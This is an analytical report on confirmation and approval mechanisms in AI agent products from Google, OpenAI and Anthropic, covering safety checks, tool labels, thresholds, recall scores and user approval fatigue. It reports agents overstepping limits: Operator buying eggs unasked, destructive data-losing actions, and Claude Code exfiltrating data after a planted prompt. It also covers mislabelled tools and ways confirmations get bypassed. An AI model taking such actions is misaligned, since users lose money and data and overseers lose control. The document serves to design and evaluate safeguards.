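Google's safety service checks each action after the model has proposed it. The fullest example is in Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*, a version of the documentation for Google Cloud customers, as of June 2026. An agent is using Google's own website, which detects unusual traffic and displays a CAPTCHA. The next steps are:

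1. The model proposes a click on the "I'm not a robot" checkbox.
2. The response includes a `safety_decision` with the value `require_confirmation` and an explanation for the user.
3. The developer's program holds the click, shows the explanation and asks, "Do you wish to proceed?"
4. If the user answers yes, the program performs the click and takes a new screenshot.
5. The program sends the screenshot back to the model, along with a `safety_acknowledgement` to record that the user agreed.
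6. The model uses the new screenshot to propose its next action.

The explanation in this example doesn't match what the program does. According to the explanation, the user should complete the CAPTCHA personally, including any further verification, which would be a takeover. But the action is labeled as needing only confirmation, and the program clicks the box itself after the user says yes. If the user had already ticked the box, the program would click the same spot again.

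A model can propose several actions at once. If the user answers no to a click, Google's sample code skips that click and any later actions in the same batch, but it can't undo earlier ones. The developer has to end the session or tell the model about the refusal. Otherwise the model may propose the same click again.

The developer's program sets the acknowledgement, so Google can't tell from it whether a person answered. Google Cloud's terms of service prohibit developers from bypassing a request for human confirmation, but nothing in the exchange forces them to ask the user.

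Another gap in the sample code in Google's October 2026 guide is that it checks only whether the safety service has made a decision, not what the decision was. If the service labeled an action as blocked, the code would treat it as one the user could approve. A more basic problem is that the service may fail to notice a risky action. The program can perform an action without asking if it has no label, so it would treat a risky action the service missed the same way as a safe one.

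OpenAI's system for developers has a similar feature called pending safety checks. In an example from November 2026, the program stops if it receives a check, and OpenAI advises adding a way for a person to approve the check only if the application can handle that. Stopping is a safer default than continuing without an answer, as Google's placeholder does.

The model and the safety service can also give conflicting signals about whether to ask the user. *How to Acknowledge “Confirming action with user” When No pending_safety_checks Are Present?*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes a case with an older preview model. The model's reasoning summary mentioned confirming an action with the user, but the list of pending safety checks was empty. The action was only a screenshot, so it probably didn't need approval. But a program that checked only the list would also miss the model's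 question if the action were a purchase.

### Labels that developers attach to tools

A developer can also decide in advance which tools need confirmation. OpenAI used this method for GPT actions, which let a customised version of ChatGPT call an outside service. The developer could mark each operation with a flag named `x-openai-isConsequential`. If the flag was true, ChatGPT asked the user for confirmation every time. If it was false, ChatGPT offered an "always allow" button that let the user stop further requests.

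If the developer left out the flag, ChatGPT treated all requests except GET requests as consequential. This default is sensible for requests that only fetch information, but it would miss the tax-credit link in OpenAI's Model Spec.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, has similar labels. A tool's provider can add a read-only hint if the tool changes nothing, and a destructive hint if it may delete or overwrite something. Without these hints, the protocol treats the tool by default as able to change things and possibly destructive. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) found that 20 of the 30 agent products it surveyed supported MCP.

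MCP calls these labels hints because the provider writes them and may be wrong or dishonest. A malicious provider could describe a tool that deletes files as read-only. The protocol therefore warns against relying on hints from untrusted providers. Codex treats a tool labelled both destructive and read-only as destructive, but this rule doesn't help when a provider labels a destructive tool only as read-only.

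Even when a tool is labeled accurately, a product that relies on the label may fail to ask when it should. A tool that sends email adds a message and deletes nothing, so its provider could correctly mark it as not destructive. A product that asked only before destructive actions would then send the email without asking. Another MCP hint marks tools that deal with outside systems, but these include web search, which rarely needs confirmation.

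Labels work best for tools that do one thing, such as deleting a file. An agent that operates a screen uses the same click tool to open a menu and to buy a flight, so a label on that tool can't distinguish the two. The problem is greater when the model writes code, because one script can contain many actions. OpenAI recommends letting GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model in 2026, operate a browser or desktop through scripts. A label on the tool that runs them would require confirmation for every script or for none.

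### Fixed rules for sites, commands and clicks

With a fixed rule, the product checks an action against a condition written in advance, such as a list of websites. Google suggests that developers limit where an agent can go, and considers a list of permitted sites more secure than a list of prohibited ones. A list of prohibited sites protects only against those that somebody thought to include. Developers can also stop Gemini from proposing a type of action, such as dragging.

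A rule can match the text of a command such as `git push`, but clicks are harder to match because the same coordinates might point to a menu on one page and a "Buy" button on the next.

In a small OpenAI example about collecting a parcel, the agent has to open a panel named "Show pickup details" and report the locker number and pickup code. Each time the model proposes a click, the program locates the panel's heading and checks whether the click would land on it. The program rejects all other clicks, as well as typing, scrolling and dragging.

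In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent makes a visitor badge for someone called Mira. The program lets the agent type only "Mira" in the name field and click only "Create badge". OpenAI names the function that applies this rule `confirm`, but it checks the proposed action and returns true or false without prompting the user. A developer who wanted the user to confirm the badge would have to make the function prompt them and wait for an answer.

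A malicious page can't easily bypass a rule this narrow, but the program also can't make a badge for anybody else. A version for everyday use would have to accept any name, including one the agent misread.

OpenAI's Decisions feature leaves the model a little more choice. The developer lists complete actions, such as sending a request to the billing team, the technical team or a reviewer, and the model chooses one. The program still has to approve and perform it. A prompt injection might make the model choose the wrong team, but it couldn't add a recipient who wasn't on the list.

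### Asking just before the last step

Google's sample instructions have the agent complete every preparatory step and ask just before the final, irreversible one, when the user can check the actual price or text. The safety service may interrupt sooner because it checks one action at a time. Google Cloud gives accepting a cookie banner as an example of an action that may need confirmation, so someone booking a restaurant might have to answer a question about cookies before the agent reaches the booking form.

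Waiting until the last step to ask for confirmation has disadvantages. The steps before it can have side effects. For example, putting a concert ticket in a basket may reserve it and keep it from other buyers. The reservation might also expire while the agent is waiting for the user.

The page can change between the user's answer and the agent's click. Google tells the agent to get the user's latest screen after a confirmation. OpenAI's parcel program checks the panel's position when the model proposes the click and again just before performing it, and stops with an error if the panel has moved.

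Checking the position wouldn't catch a change in price. If a user approves a $180 fare and the page then shows $210, the agent should ask again, because the user hasn't agreed to the higher price. Google's sample instructions don't cover this case, though a model that checked the latest screen might detect the difference.

OpenAI also recommends checking the result afterwards. In its booking demo, the agent fills in a fictional reservation, asks for approval before submitting it, and then checks the saved details. That last check may reveal a mistake while the user still has time to cancel.

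### Approving a plan or each action

In the London trip example, approving the whole plan means fewer interruptions, while approving each purchase lets the user see the actual flight and hotel. Approving a script falls between the two. OpenAI's sample code shows the user the script the model has written and runs it only if the user types "yes". After any other answer, the program tells the model that the user declined. Because a script can repeat a step hundreds of times, a single yes might approve hundreds of actions.

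A script is more exact than the London plan because the program runs the same text that the user approved. But the user has to be able to read code, and even a programmer may not know what a script will do if the result depends on what the agent finds. For example, an instruction to open the first search result could lead to a different website each time.

When users approve each action separately, they may not see how the actions fit together. Exporting a customer list might look routine, and so might uploading a file to a shared folder. If a plan showed both steps, the user could see that the agent was about to share the customer list.

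But a plan protects the user only if the agent follows it, so software would need to check later actions against the plan, as with OpenAI's proposed scope record.

Developers can combine the two methods. OpenAI suggests giving scripts a way to pause for the user's confirmation. A user could approve a script that compares 20 hotels, and the script could pause to ask again before paying for one. This seems better than either method alone, because the user answers only two questions and still sees the final price.

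### Watch Mode

Watch Mode paused ChatGPT agent if the user stopped supervising it in a sensitive context, such as a bank account. It didn't ask about any particular action. Once on, it stayed on for the rest of the task, so an agent that checked a bank balance and then looked up train times would still have needed supervision during the second step. This was sensible because the agent could have carried information from the bank's website to a less trustworthy one.

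OpenAI listed Watch Mode as a safeguard against prompt injection, harmful requests and mistakes, including failures to ask for confirmation. A user who was watching could stop a purchase even if the model hadn't asked about it. But OpenAI's description mentions only inactivity and leaving the conversation as signs that a user isn't watching, and someone could keep the conversation open while looking at their phone.

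Watch Mode also depended on recognising which contexts were sensitive. Operator had Watch Mode too, but still bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without his approval. Perhaps a grocery site didn't count as sensitive, or perhaps Fowler hadn't yet left his computer when Operator placed the order.

It's unclear whether any current OpenAI product still has Watch Mode. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers products through the end of 2025, lists ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's Atlas browser among five products with such a mode. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent. Its newer cloud browser can keep working after the user leaves, so it can't require constant supervision, but it could still pause on particular websites.

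In OpenAI's booking demo for developers, the user can watch the browser, take control, hand it back or stop the agent, but doesn't have to watch all the time.

### Who can loosen the rules

Google lets developers disable some of the safety service's policies. This can remove protections for the people who use the finished product, who may not know it.

Even with a policy disabled, the safety service may still require confirmation, and the developer's program must be able to handle it. Google added this warning on June 25, 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation.

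Google's policies overlap, which may be one reason to keep the code for asking the user even after disabling a policy. For example, a developer might disable the data modification policy so that an agent can tidy a folder without interruptions. If the folder contains a tax return, the separate policy on sensitive records could still apply. Without that code, the developer would have no proper way to respond.

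OpenAI's current guide leaves more of the rules to developers. As of November 2026, a developer can supply a function that receives each proposed action and decides whether to allow it. The function could require a person's approval for every click, require it only for payments, or approve everything. OpenAI advises developers to ask for approval before the agent makes changes, but a custom function doesn't have to follow that advice. The developer still has to handle OpenAI's pending safety checks, which are separate from this function.

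When an agent uses a remote MCP tool from an outside service, OpenAI's system calls the service directly, without going through the developer's program. If the tool requires approval, the developer's program must answer an approval request. OpenAI also recommends enforcing permissions within the tool itself, which would protect the user even if the program approved everything.

On business platforms, the employee who builds an agent often chooses which of its actions need approval. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but the builder can change this. Agents that start automatically, such as when someone edits a customer record, can run in the background without approval. The employee whose edit starts the agent may have had no part in setting its approval rules.

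### How many products document their approvals

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* records 45 details about each of 30 products, including when the product required the user's approval. Three command-line agents required explicit confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

These seven aren't all the products with approvals, because business platforms such as HubSpot's let the builder decide. The figures for browser agents are also hard to reconcile. Staufer and colleagues found that Perplexity's Comet and an agent from Browser Use gave users no way to be involved during a task. Adding these two to the four that ask makes six, but the survey covers only five browser agents. One of the figures may include a chat product with a browser, such as ChatGPT agent.

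The researchers relied on public information, so they may have missed approval systems that companies hadn't described publicly. They also didn't test whether the products asked when they were supposed to. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

Some of the survey's findings are already out of date. Claude Code, one of the products it covered, no longer asks before every file edit by default.

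Twenty of the 30 products had documentation on how a user could pause or stop an agent. Fewer had a documented requirement for the agent to ask for confirmation. Four had no documented way to pause or stop an agent, including HubSpot's Breeze, even though its agents could run on their own.

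## How vague terms leave the threshold to the model

When an agent decides for itself which actions need confirmation, developers often describe those actions with an adjective. OpenAI promised confirmations for "high-impact actions" in ChatGPT agent. Google uses "consequential" in its sample instructions, and OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec tells the model to lean towards asking before "potentially costly actions". Almost anyone would apply all three terms to a $5,000 bank transfer and none of them to scrolling down a page. For the many actions in between, the model has to set the threshold.

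### Which terms have definitions

Some of these terms come with a list, some with an example or two, and some with no explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses another term, "high-risk actions", for the actions covered by the company's confirmation policy.

| Term | Where the developer uses it | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| "Consequential actions" | Google's sample instructions, October 2026 | A list of categories, including "any purchase" |
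| "Actions that affect the state of the world" | ChatGPT agent's system card, July 2025 | Two examples: completing a purchase and sending an email |
| "Sensitive context" | ChatGPT agent's system card, July 2025 | Two examples: a logged-in email account and a bank account |
| "High-risk actions" | GPT-5.4 Thinking's system card, March 2026 | A policy that the card doesn't reproduce |
| "High-impact actions" | OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent | Nothing |
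| "Potentially costly actions" | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Nothing |

Only Google's term comes close to having a definition. A model following the sample instructions can check an action against the list and proceed if nothing matches, without having to work out what makes an action consequential.

The phrase about the state of the world is too broad to take literally, since opening an email can mark it as read and loading a page can add to a visitor count. OpenAI's two examples show that it meant something much narrower, but not how much narrower. In the same card, OpenAI also says the agent will ask before "certain kinds of actions online", which is no more specific. OpenAI must have had a fuller definition internally, since somebody had to decide which actions to include in its confirmation tests.

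The meaning of "sensitive" depends on what it describes. OpenAI used it for the account an agent was working in, while Google uses it for records and for identifiers such as Social Security numbers. An agent sorting newsletters in an email account is therefore in a sensitive context by OpenAI's standard, though it may not handle anything Google would call sensitive.

"Potentially costly" is the hardest term to define, because almost any action could be costly in some circumstances. OpenAI doesn't limit the cost to money, and in nearby passages it also mentions time, data and access. The phrase applies only when something already seems wrong, such as an instruction that doesn't fit what the user appears to want. OpenAI also doesn't want an agent to ask repeatedly about "trivial actions", but it doesn't define that term either.

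### Three borderline actions

Accepting a calendar invitation, making a $3 refundable purchase and editing a shared document are ordinary tasks for an agent. None is obviously dangerous, but each has an effect outside the conversation.

| Guidance | Accepting an invitation | $3 refundable purchase | Editing a shared document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's sample instructions | Unclear | Confirm | Proceed, with exceptions |
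| Google's built-in policies | Unclear | Confirm or refuse | Unclear |
| ChatGPT agent's system card | Unclear | Confirm | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Depends on the scope | Depends on the scope | Depends on the scope |
| Claude in Chrome guide, August 2026 | Not named | Refuse | Not named |

The app purchase is the easiest case to decide because three of the five texts explicitly mention purchases and Google's built-in policy covers retail checkout. These rules may be too strict, since a user who has asked for a $3 app probably doesn't want to discuss the purchase. The Model Spec is more flexible and lets the agent buy the app if the user has already agreed to a budget that covers it. But if the user has only said "get me something to scan receipts with", the agent has to decide whether that included permission to spend $3.

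Accepting a meeting invitation changes the user's calendar and usually notifies the organiser. Google requires confirmation before an agent sends a message "on any platform", but the notice could fairly be read as either a message or a calendar entry, and a model will ask only if it reads it as a message. OpenAI's rule for its cloud browser, which covers any "real-world commitment", is similarly unclear about whether promising to attend a meeting counts. If the agent accepts without asking, the user can decline later, but by then the organiser may have turned down another time that suited everyone else.

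For the shared document, the Model Spec comes closest to naming the action, because it lists "modifying external documents" as a side effect. But it doesn't require an agent to ask before every side effect it lists. OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent asked before editing a document's permissions, which is different from editing its text. Under Google's sample instructions, the agent should edit the document without asking unless it contains something like a medical record. A cautious model might also decide that adding text to a document other people can read counts as sharing data with them.

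Even a model that decided to ask would have trouble doing so just before the final step, as Google wants, because many shared documents save automatically and have no final step. Colleagues can read the new text while the agent is still typing it. The agent would have to show the user its wording in the conversation instead. It could also leave a suggested edit that somebody can reject, which fits OpenAI's preference for methods that disrupt the user and other people as little as possible.

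### When a question is worth its cost

The trade-off behind all of these terms can be written as a rule. If *p* is the chance that the user doesn't want the action, and *L* is the loss if the agent takes it anyway, then the expected loss from acting without asking is *p* × *L*.

Asking has a cost, *c*, which includes the user's time and any delay. It also doesn't always work. Let *r* be the chance that the user notices the problem when asked. The agent then still has an expected loss of (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L*, on top of *c*. Asking is the cheaper choice when

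c + (1 − r) × p × L < p × L

which simplifies to

**r × p × L > c**

The figures below are invented, but they show how the rule separates archiving an email from buying a $400 non-refundable ticket.

| | Archiving an email | Buying the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance the action is unwanted | 5% | 5% |
| *L*, loss if it is | $1 | $400 |
| *r*, chance the user catches it | 80% | 80% |
| *c*, cost of asking | $0.25 | $0.25 |
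| *r* × *p* × *L* | $0.04 | $16 |
| Result | Proceed | Ask |

With these figures, the agent should ask about the ticket unless it is more than 99.9% sure that the user wants it. Asking about the email would be worthwhile only if the possible loss were above $6.25. The expected loss on the $3 purchase is 12 cents, even if a mistake would lose the user the whole $3, so the rule would let the agent buy the app without asking, while Google's list would require it to ask.

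The model has to guess most of these numbers. *L* is fairly easy to estimate for a ticket, because the model can usually read the price on the screen, but harder for an email. If the archived message was a reminder about a bill with a $50 late fee, the result rises from 4 cents to $2, and the agent should have asked.

The chance that the action is unwanted, *p*, is even harder to estimate, because the model has to judge how likely it is to be wrong. A model that has misunderstood the request will tend to set *p* too low, and no formula protects the user from that mistake. For example, Operator placed a $31.43 order for eggs when Geoffrey Fowler had asked only for a search, so the chance that he didn't want the order was high. At 90%, the rule gives $22.63, and the agent should clearly ask. But if Operator had mistaken the search for an order and put the chance at 0.5%, the rule would give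 13 cents, and the agent would go ahead without asking. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what went wrong in that case.

The model can't observe *r* directly, but it can influence it. For example, a user is more likely to spot a wrong date if the question includes the date. The cost of asking, *c*, depends on whether the user is available. Twenty-five cents is reasonable for somebody at the computer. If the user is asleep and the fare will probably rise by $60 before morning, *c* is $60 and, under the rule, the model should buy the ticket without asking. Many people would object, since an unauthorised $400 purchase bothers them more than a fare increase of the same expected size. They would want *L* to be larger than the price on the screen.

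OpenAI tells the model to minimise "expected irreversible costs" when the user's goals are unclear. This instruction covers both *p* and *L* but gives no values for either. Agreeing on a scope with the user is one way to estimate them better. OpenAI wants a scope to resolve "the most consequential uncertainties about the user's goals and values", and a user who sets a budget or says "don't wake me" supplies information that the model would otherwise have to guess.

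### How often ChatGPT agent asked

ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have. OpenAI reported about the same confirmation recall, 90.8% and 92.1%, for the two versions of its predecessor, Operator.

OpenAI calls the 91.0% an underestimate because "a large fraction of the failures are false negatives". This presumably means the agent did ask in those cases and the test missed it. OpenAI doesn't say how large the fraction was.

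If recall really were 91% and each action were independent, an agent would handle all ten of ten such actions correctly 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39) and miss at least one 61% of the time. If half of the recorded failures were actually correct, recall would be 95.5% and the chance of at least one miss would fall to 37%.

The assumption that failures are independent is probably wrong. A model that doesn't recognise calendar replies as messages will tend to miss all of them, so one user could see the same failure every day while another never sees it. The 61% is still a useful warning against reading 91% as "nearly always", especially for an agent that takes many actions per task.

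The misses also don't all matter equally. In the three categories that OpenAI considers critical, the agent scored 100% for permissions and financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes communications. A score of 99.9% requires at least 667 trials, because a single miss in fewer trials would round to 99.8% or lower. OpenAI doesn't say how many trials produced the two perfect scores, which makes them harder to interpret. Still, the results suggest that most of the misses involved actions with a smaller potential loss, which matter less under the decision rule.

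OpenAI's results for ChatGPT agent don't show how often it asks for confirmation needlessly, so a high score could reflect good judgement or a habit of asking about everything. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 100 of them need confirmation. An agent that asks before every action has a recall of 100%, but 900 of its requests are unnecessary. One that asks before 91 of the 100 and before 20 others has a recall of only 91%, but most people would much rather use it.

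### Newer tests

Until March 2026, OpenAI trained a single policy on when to ask the user for confirmation into its models. It trained GPT-5.4 Thinking instead to follow a written policy that the model receives with each conversation, along with any confirmation policy the developer adds. OpenAI can now change its own policy quickly if it finds a problem, without retraining the model.

OpenAI also replaced the test with what it calls an improved version, so the 2026 scores aren't directly comparable with the 91.0% from 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes results on the new test for four older models.

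| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The score for general confirmations has hardly moved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship that followed in July, didn't improve on it. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card*, a third-party summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), gives Sol 0.98 for financial confirmations, 0.99 for high-risk ones and 0.93 for general ones. The differences are small and could be noise. But if 0.94 is a recall figure, ten independent actions would still include at least one miss 46% of the time.

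OpenAI doesn't explain in the GPT-5.5 card exactly what a score of 0.94 measures, or whether a needless question counts against the model. It also ran these tests offline, so they don't show how often agents asked real users for confirmation.

OpenAI now tracks needless confirmation requests in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took de-identified conversations, had the new model write a new final reply, and used automated labels to estimate how often various problems would occur. One label is "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which OpenAI groups with deceptive behaviours and had previously found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Because the estimate covers ordinary conversations, it can't be combined with the computer-use scores to show how many of an agent's confirmation requests were necessary.

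On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 did, yet its overall score was almost the same (62.6% compared with 63.3%). OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 did better when the user had already provided enough information and worse when something might be missing. These were clarifying questions, not confirmations, but an agent that asks for confirmation less often could have the same trade-off, and an average score might not reveal it.

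### What agents do when they don't ask

Because a missed confirmation does no harm if the action was the right one, OpenAI also tests whether its models avoid damaging a user's work. It reports that scores on this test of destructive actions rose from 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex to 0.90 for GPT-5.5.

The problem is harder when an agent has worked for a long time in a folder that the user is also changing. OpenAI tests this by asking the agent to undo its own changes and leave the user's alone. GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work in 57% of these tests, up from 53% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 18% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It perfectly reversed its own changes in 52%, up from 18% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 9% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

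OpenAI chose difficult cases, so these aren't everyday failure rates. But they do show a weakness in relying on the model to estimate *p*, because an agent can't reliably decide when to ask before deleting changes if it can't tell whose they are.

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take "misaligned and potentially destructive actions", including unauthorised transactions and data loss, in realistic browsing and workplace settings. Tenten, a company that writes about AI tools for developers, reports that the rate of unintended behaviour in OpenAI's internal computer-use test was 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra. With a feature called Auto-Review turned on, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%.

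If those second-hand figures are right, Auto-Review removed about four-fifths of Sol's unintended behaviour but only a quarter of Astra's. A separate check may matter less as the model improves, though 1.8% is still a lot for an agent that works all day. The figures don't show how often the agents asked for confirmation, because an agent could avoid an unwanted transaction by asking, by refusing, or by never considering it.

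### Lists or judgement

The best argument for leaving the threshold to the model is that no list can cover every action. Google's sample list includes downloading a file but not deleting one, and no list of payment types would have flagged a payment to the supplier whose bank details suddenly changed. OpenAI expects its models to fill in missing details themselves while controlling side effects, which they couldn't do if they could act only on cases someone had written down.

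But developers could let the model ask about unlisted actions without letting it skip confirmation for listed ones. The agent would then have to ask about a purchase however sure it was, and could still stop to ask about the altered invoice. With this rule, the agent would probably have asked before buying Fowler's eggs, provided that the model recognised it was making a purchase. The drawback is that users would get some unnecessary questions about $3 apps.

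Lists also make a model's behaviour more predictable. OpenAI's Model Spec gives a similar reason for including default instructions. A model could in theory work out the right behaviour from broad principles, but OpenAI considers it impractical to do this "on the fly" and says it makes behaviour less predictable for people. OpenAI's examples are about how much to explain a piece of code and how to discuss politics, but the reasoning applies at least as well to spending money, where a user who predicts wrongly loses more.

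A list is also easier to test. Testers can check the rule about purchases by writing 200 shopping tasks, knowing that the agent should ask for confirmation in every one. To test a rule about "high-impact actions", they would first have to agree on whether accepting a calendar invitation counts. If they disagreed, the same agent could receive two different recall scores for the same behavior.

OpenAI's results fit this argument but don't prove it. Its models score 0.98 or more in the two named categories and 0.91 to 0.94 on general confirmations, but OpenAI may have trained them more heavily on payments because mistakes there are worse. A payment also usually has an obvious final button, which may make it easier for a model to recognize when to ask.

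A list doesn't remove the need for judgement either. An agent told to confirm "any purchase" must still decide whether that includes a free trial that starts charging next month. Testers also tend to choose clear examples, so an agent with a perfect score on purchases may still mishandle the free trial. Every list also needs a rule for actions it leaves out. Google's sample instructions tell the agent to proceed with them, so any action the developer omits is allowed without confirmation. GPT actions did the opposite for most requests, treating those without an `isConsequential` flag as consequential. That is safer when the developer has forgotten something, but the user has to answer more questions.

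Reversibility would be a better test for unlisted actions than either of those defaults. An agent could proceed if it can undo the action itself before it affects anyone else, and ask otherwise. It could then archive an email or rename a private file, but would have to ask before accepting an invitation or changing a document that colleagues are reading. The model would still have to judge what it can undo, but that is a narrower question than whether an action is "high-impact", and a tester can check the model's answer by having it try to undo the action.

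OpenAI's newer system combines the two approaches, with a written policy for high-risk actions and a model that interprets it. The main drawback is that users can't see where the threshold is, because the system card describes how the policy reaches the model but doesn't reproduce its text. OpenAI can also update the policy rapidly, so an agent could start or stop asking for confirmation of an action even if the model stayed the same.

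Users could solve part of the problem, since they know best how much an interruption bothers them. One person might want to approve every purchase and another only those above $20. In March 2026, OpenAI said it could let users customise their confirmation policy, for example by making it stricter in some areas, but wasn't launching this for end users. Its April description of the same system mentions customisation only for developers.

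## Confirmation fatigue and the shift to fewer prompts

A confirmation only helps if the user reads it. People who have to approve many routine actions tend to stop reading the prompts, and may then approve a consequential action without checking it. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by building coding agents that ask less often and have a second AI model make many of the decisions that users used to make.

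### Habituation to warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they see repeatedly. Researchers studied it in computer users long before agents existed. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes an experiment that used brain scans to measure people's reactions to repeated security warnings. The response weakened by the second viewing and kept falling with each repetition. It also fell more for security warnings than for general software.

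In another experiment from the same review, 53% of participants clicked through security warnings on a banking site and entered their passwords. Habituation may not fully explain this, because people also ignore warnings they don't understand. But the review found that the habit can spread to other websites, where participants remembered earlier warnings and treated new ones the same way.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a 2012 finding by Felt and colleagues that few users pay attention to or understand the permission screens shown when they install an app. The paper argues that agents add a new problem, because an action may not show the information a user needs to judge it. A request to upload `report.csv` looks harmless unless the user remembers what the agent put in that file ten steps earlier.

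This evidence concerns people and older software, so the percentages don't carry over to agents. Security warnings are meant to make people stop, while confirmations usually concern something they asked for, so confirmations could be even easier to approve by habit.

OpenAI warned in its October 2025 Model Spec that asking for multiple confirmations of trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". For example, a user who is asked unnecessarily to confirm renaming a file could become more likely to approve a later payment without checking it.

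### How often Claude Code users approve

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that when Claude Code still asked before every file write and command, approval fatigue appeared within weeks and users approved about 93% of prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests they will say no when they have something substantial to consider. However, they may have rejected many of those plans because they preferred a different approach, not because they saw a danger.

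An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

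Fatigue would explain that decline, but it can't easily explain why about 83% of the commands got through early on. Some testers may not have understood the command. Others may have cared less because the test environment contained none of their own files. The experiment suggests that people review commands poorly from the start and then get worse.

Many users also choose to approve agents' actions automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic's 2026 study of how much autonomy people give agents. New Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from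 approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. Users can fix a badly written function this way, but an interruption may come too late to prevent the loss of a database.

Agents also pause for reasons other than confirmation. In the same study, Claude paused most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses). Only 11% of its pauses were to get approval before an action.

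According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without confirmation. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which is close to allowing anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions altogether.

Independent research has found similar behaviour. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports fell into both groups). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Because the study looked only at reported problems, its figures can't be used to estimate how often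 automatic approval leads to harm.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that people may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than because they trust the agent more. A product that learned from past approvals could wrongly treat these as the user's preferences.

### The $400 ticket with a tired user

Under the decision rule, a question is worth asking when *r* × *p* × *L* exceeds the cost of asking. The earlier example of a $400 non-refundable ticket assumed an 80% chance (*r*) that the user would catch a mistake. The table below shows lower values of *r*, with the same 5% chance that the purchase is unwanted and the same 25-cent cost of asking.

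| Chance that the user catches the mistake | Value of asking about the ticket | Smallest loss worth asking about |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $16.00 | $6.25 |
| 17% | $3.40 | $29.41 |
| 5% | $1.00 | $100.00 |
| 1% | $0.20 | $500.00 |

The 17% and 5% figures come from Anthropic's testers. They are only illustrations here, because most people find a ticket easier to check than a command.

Asking about the ticket is worth 25 cents unless the user's chance of catching a mistake falls below 1.25%. As fatigue lowers that chance, questions about smaller losses stop being worth asking much sooner. A question about a $50 purchase is worth asking if the user has a 17% chance of catching a mistake, but not if the chance is 5%.

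Buying the ticket is still unsafe once the user has stopped reading the prompts. The expected loss is about $20 whether or not the agent asks, because asking no longer protects anyone. It would be better to restore the user's attention, or to make the mistake less likely or less expensive.

The calculation also leaves out how each question affects later ones. If 50 routine prompts reduce the user's chance of catching a mistake from 17% to 5%, the question about the ticket loses $2.40 of its value, or about 5 cents per routine prompt. If the user then buys ten such tickets, the loss is 48 cents per routine prompt, which is more than the 25 cents originally counted as the cost of asking.

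*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards for the same coding agent, one that asks for approval five times and one that asks hundreds of times. The second flags a malicious action near the end, but the reviewer is tired by then and approves it. The paper argues that because human attention is limited, a safeguard that flags more actions can prevent less harm.

### Plans, sandboxes and reversible changes

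The simplest way to reduce prompts is to have the user approve a plan once. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users engage with plans more than with individual requests.

A sandbox reduces the need for approval by limiting what an agent can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that Claude Code's sandbox needs limits on both files and network connections. An agent could otherwise send out sensitive files over an unrestricted network, or use unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and reach the network. Commands that stay inside the sandbox can run without a prompt, so the user only has to decide about exceptions.

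Anthropic says sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure doesn't measure safety, but the sandbox also limits the damage an unreviewed action can do.

Limits on file and network access can stop data theft even when the agent's instructions appear legitimate. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt to steal data, and Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 runs. A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's instructions would have found no mismatch, because the user had supplied the instructions, but access limits could still have stopped the theft.

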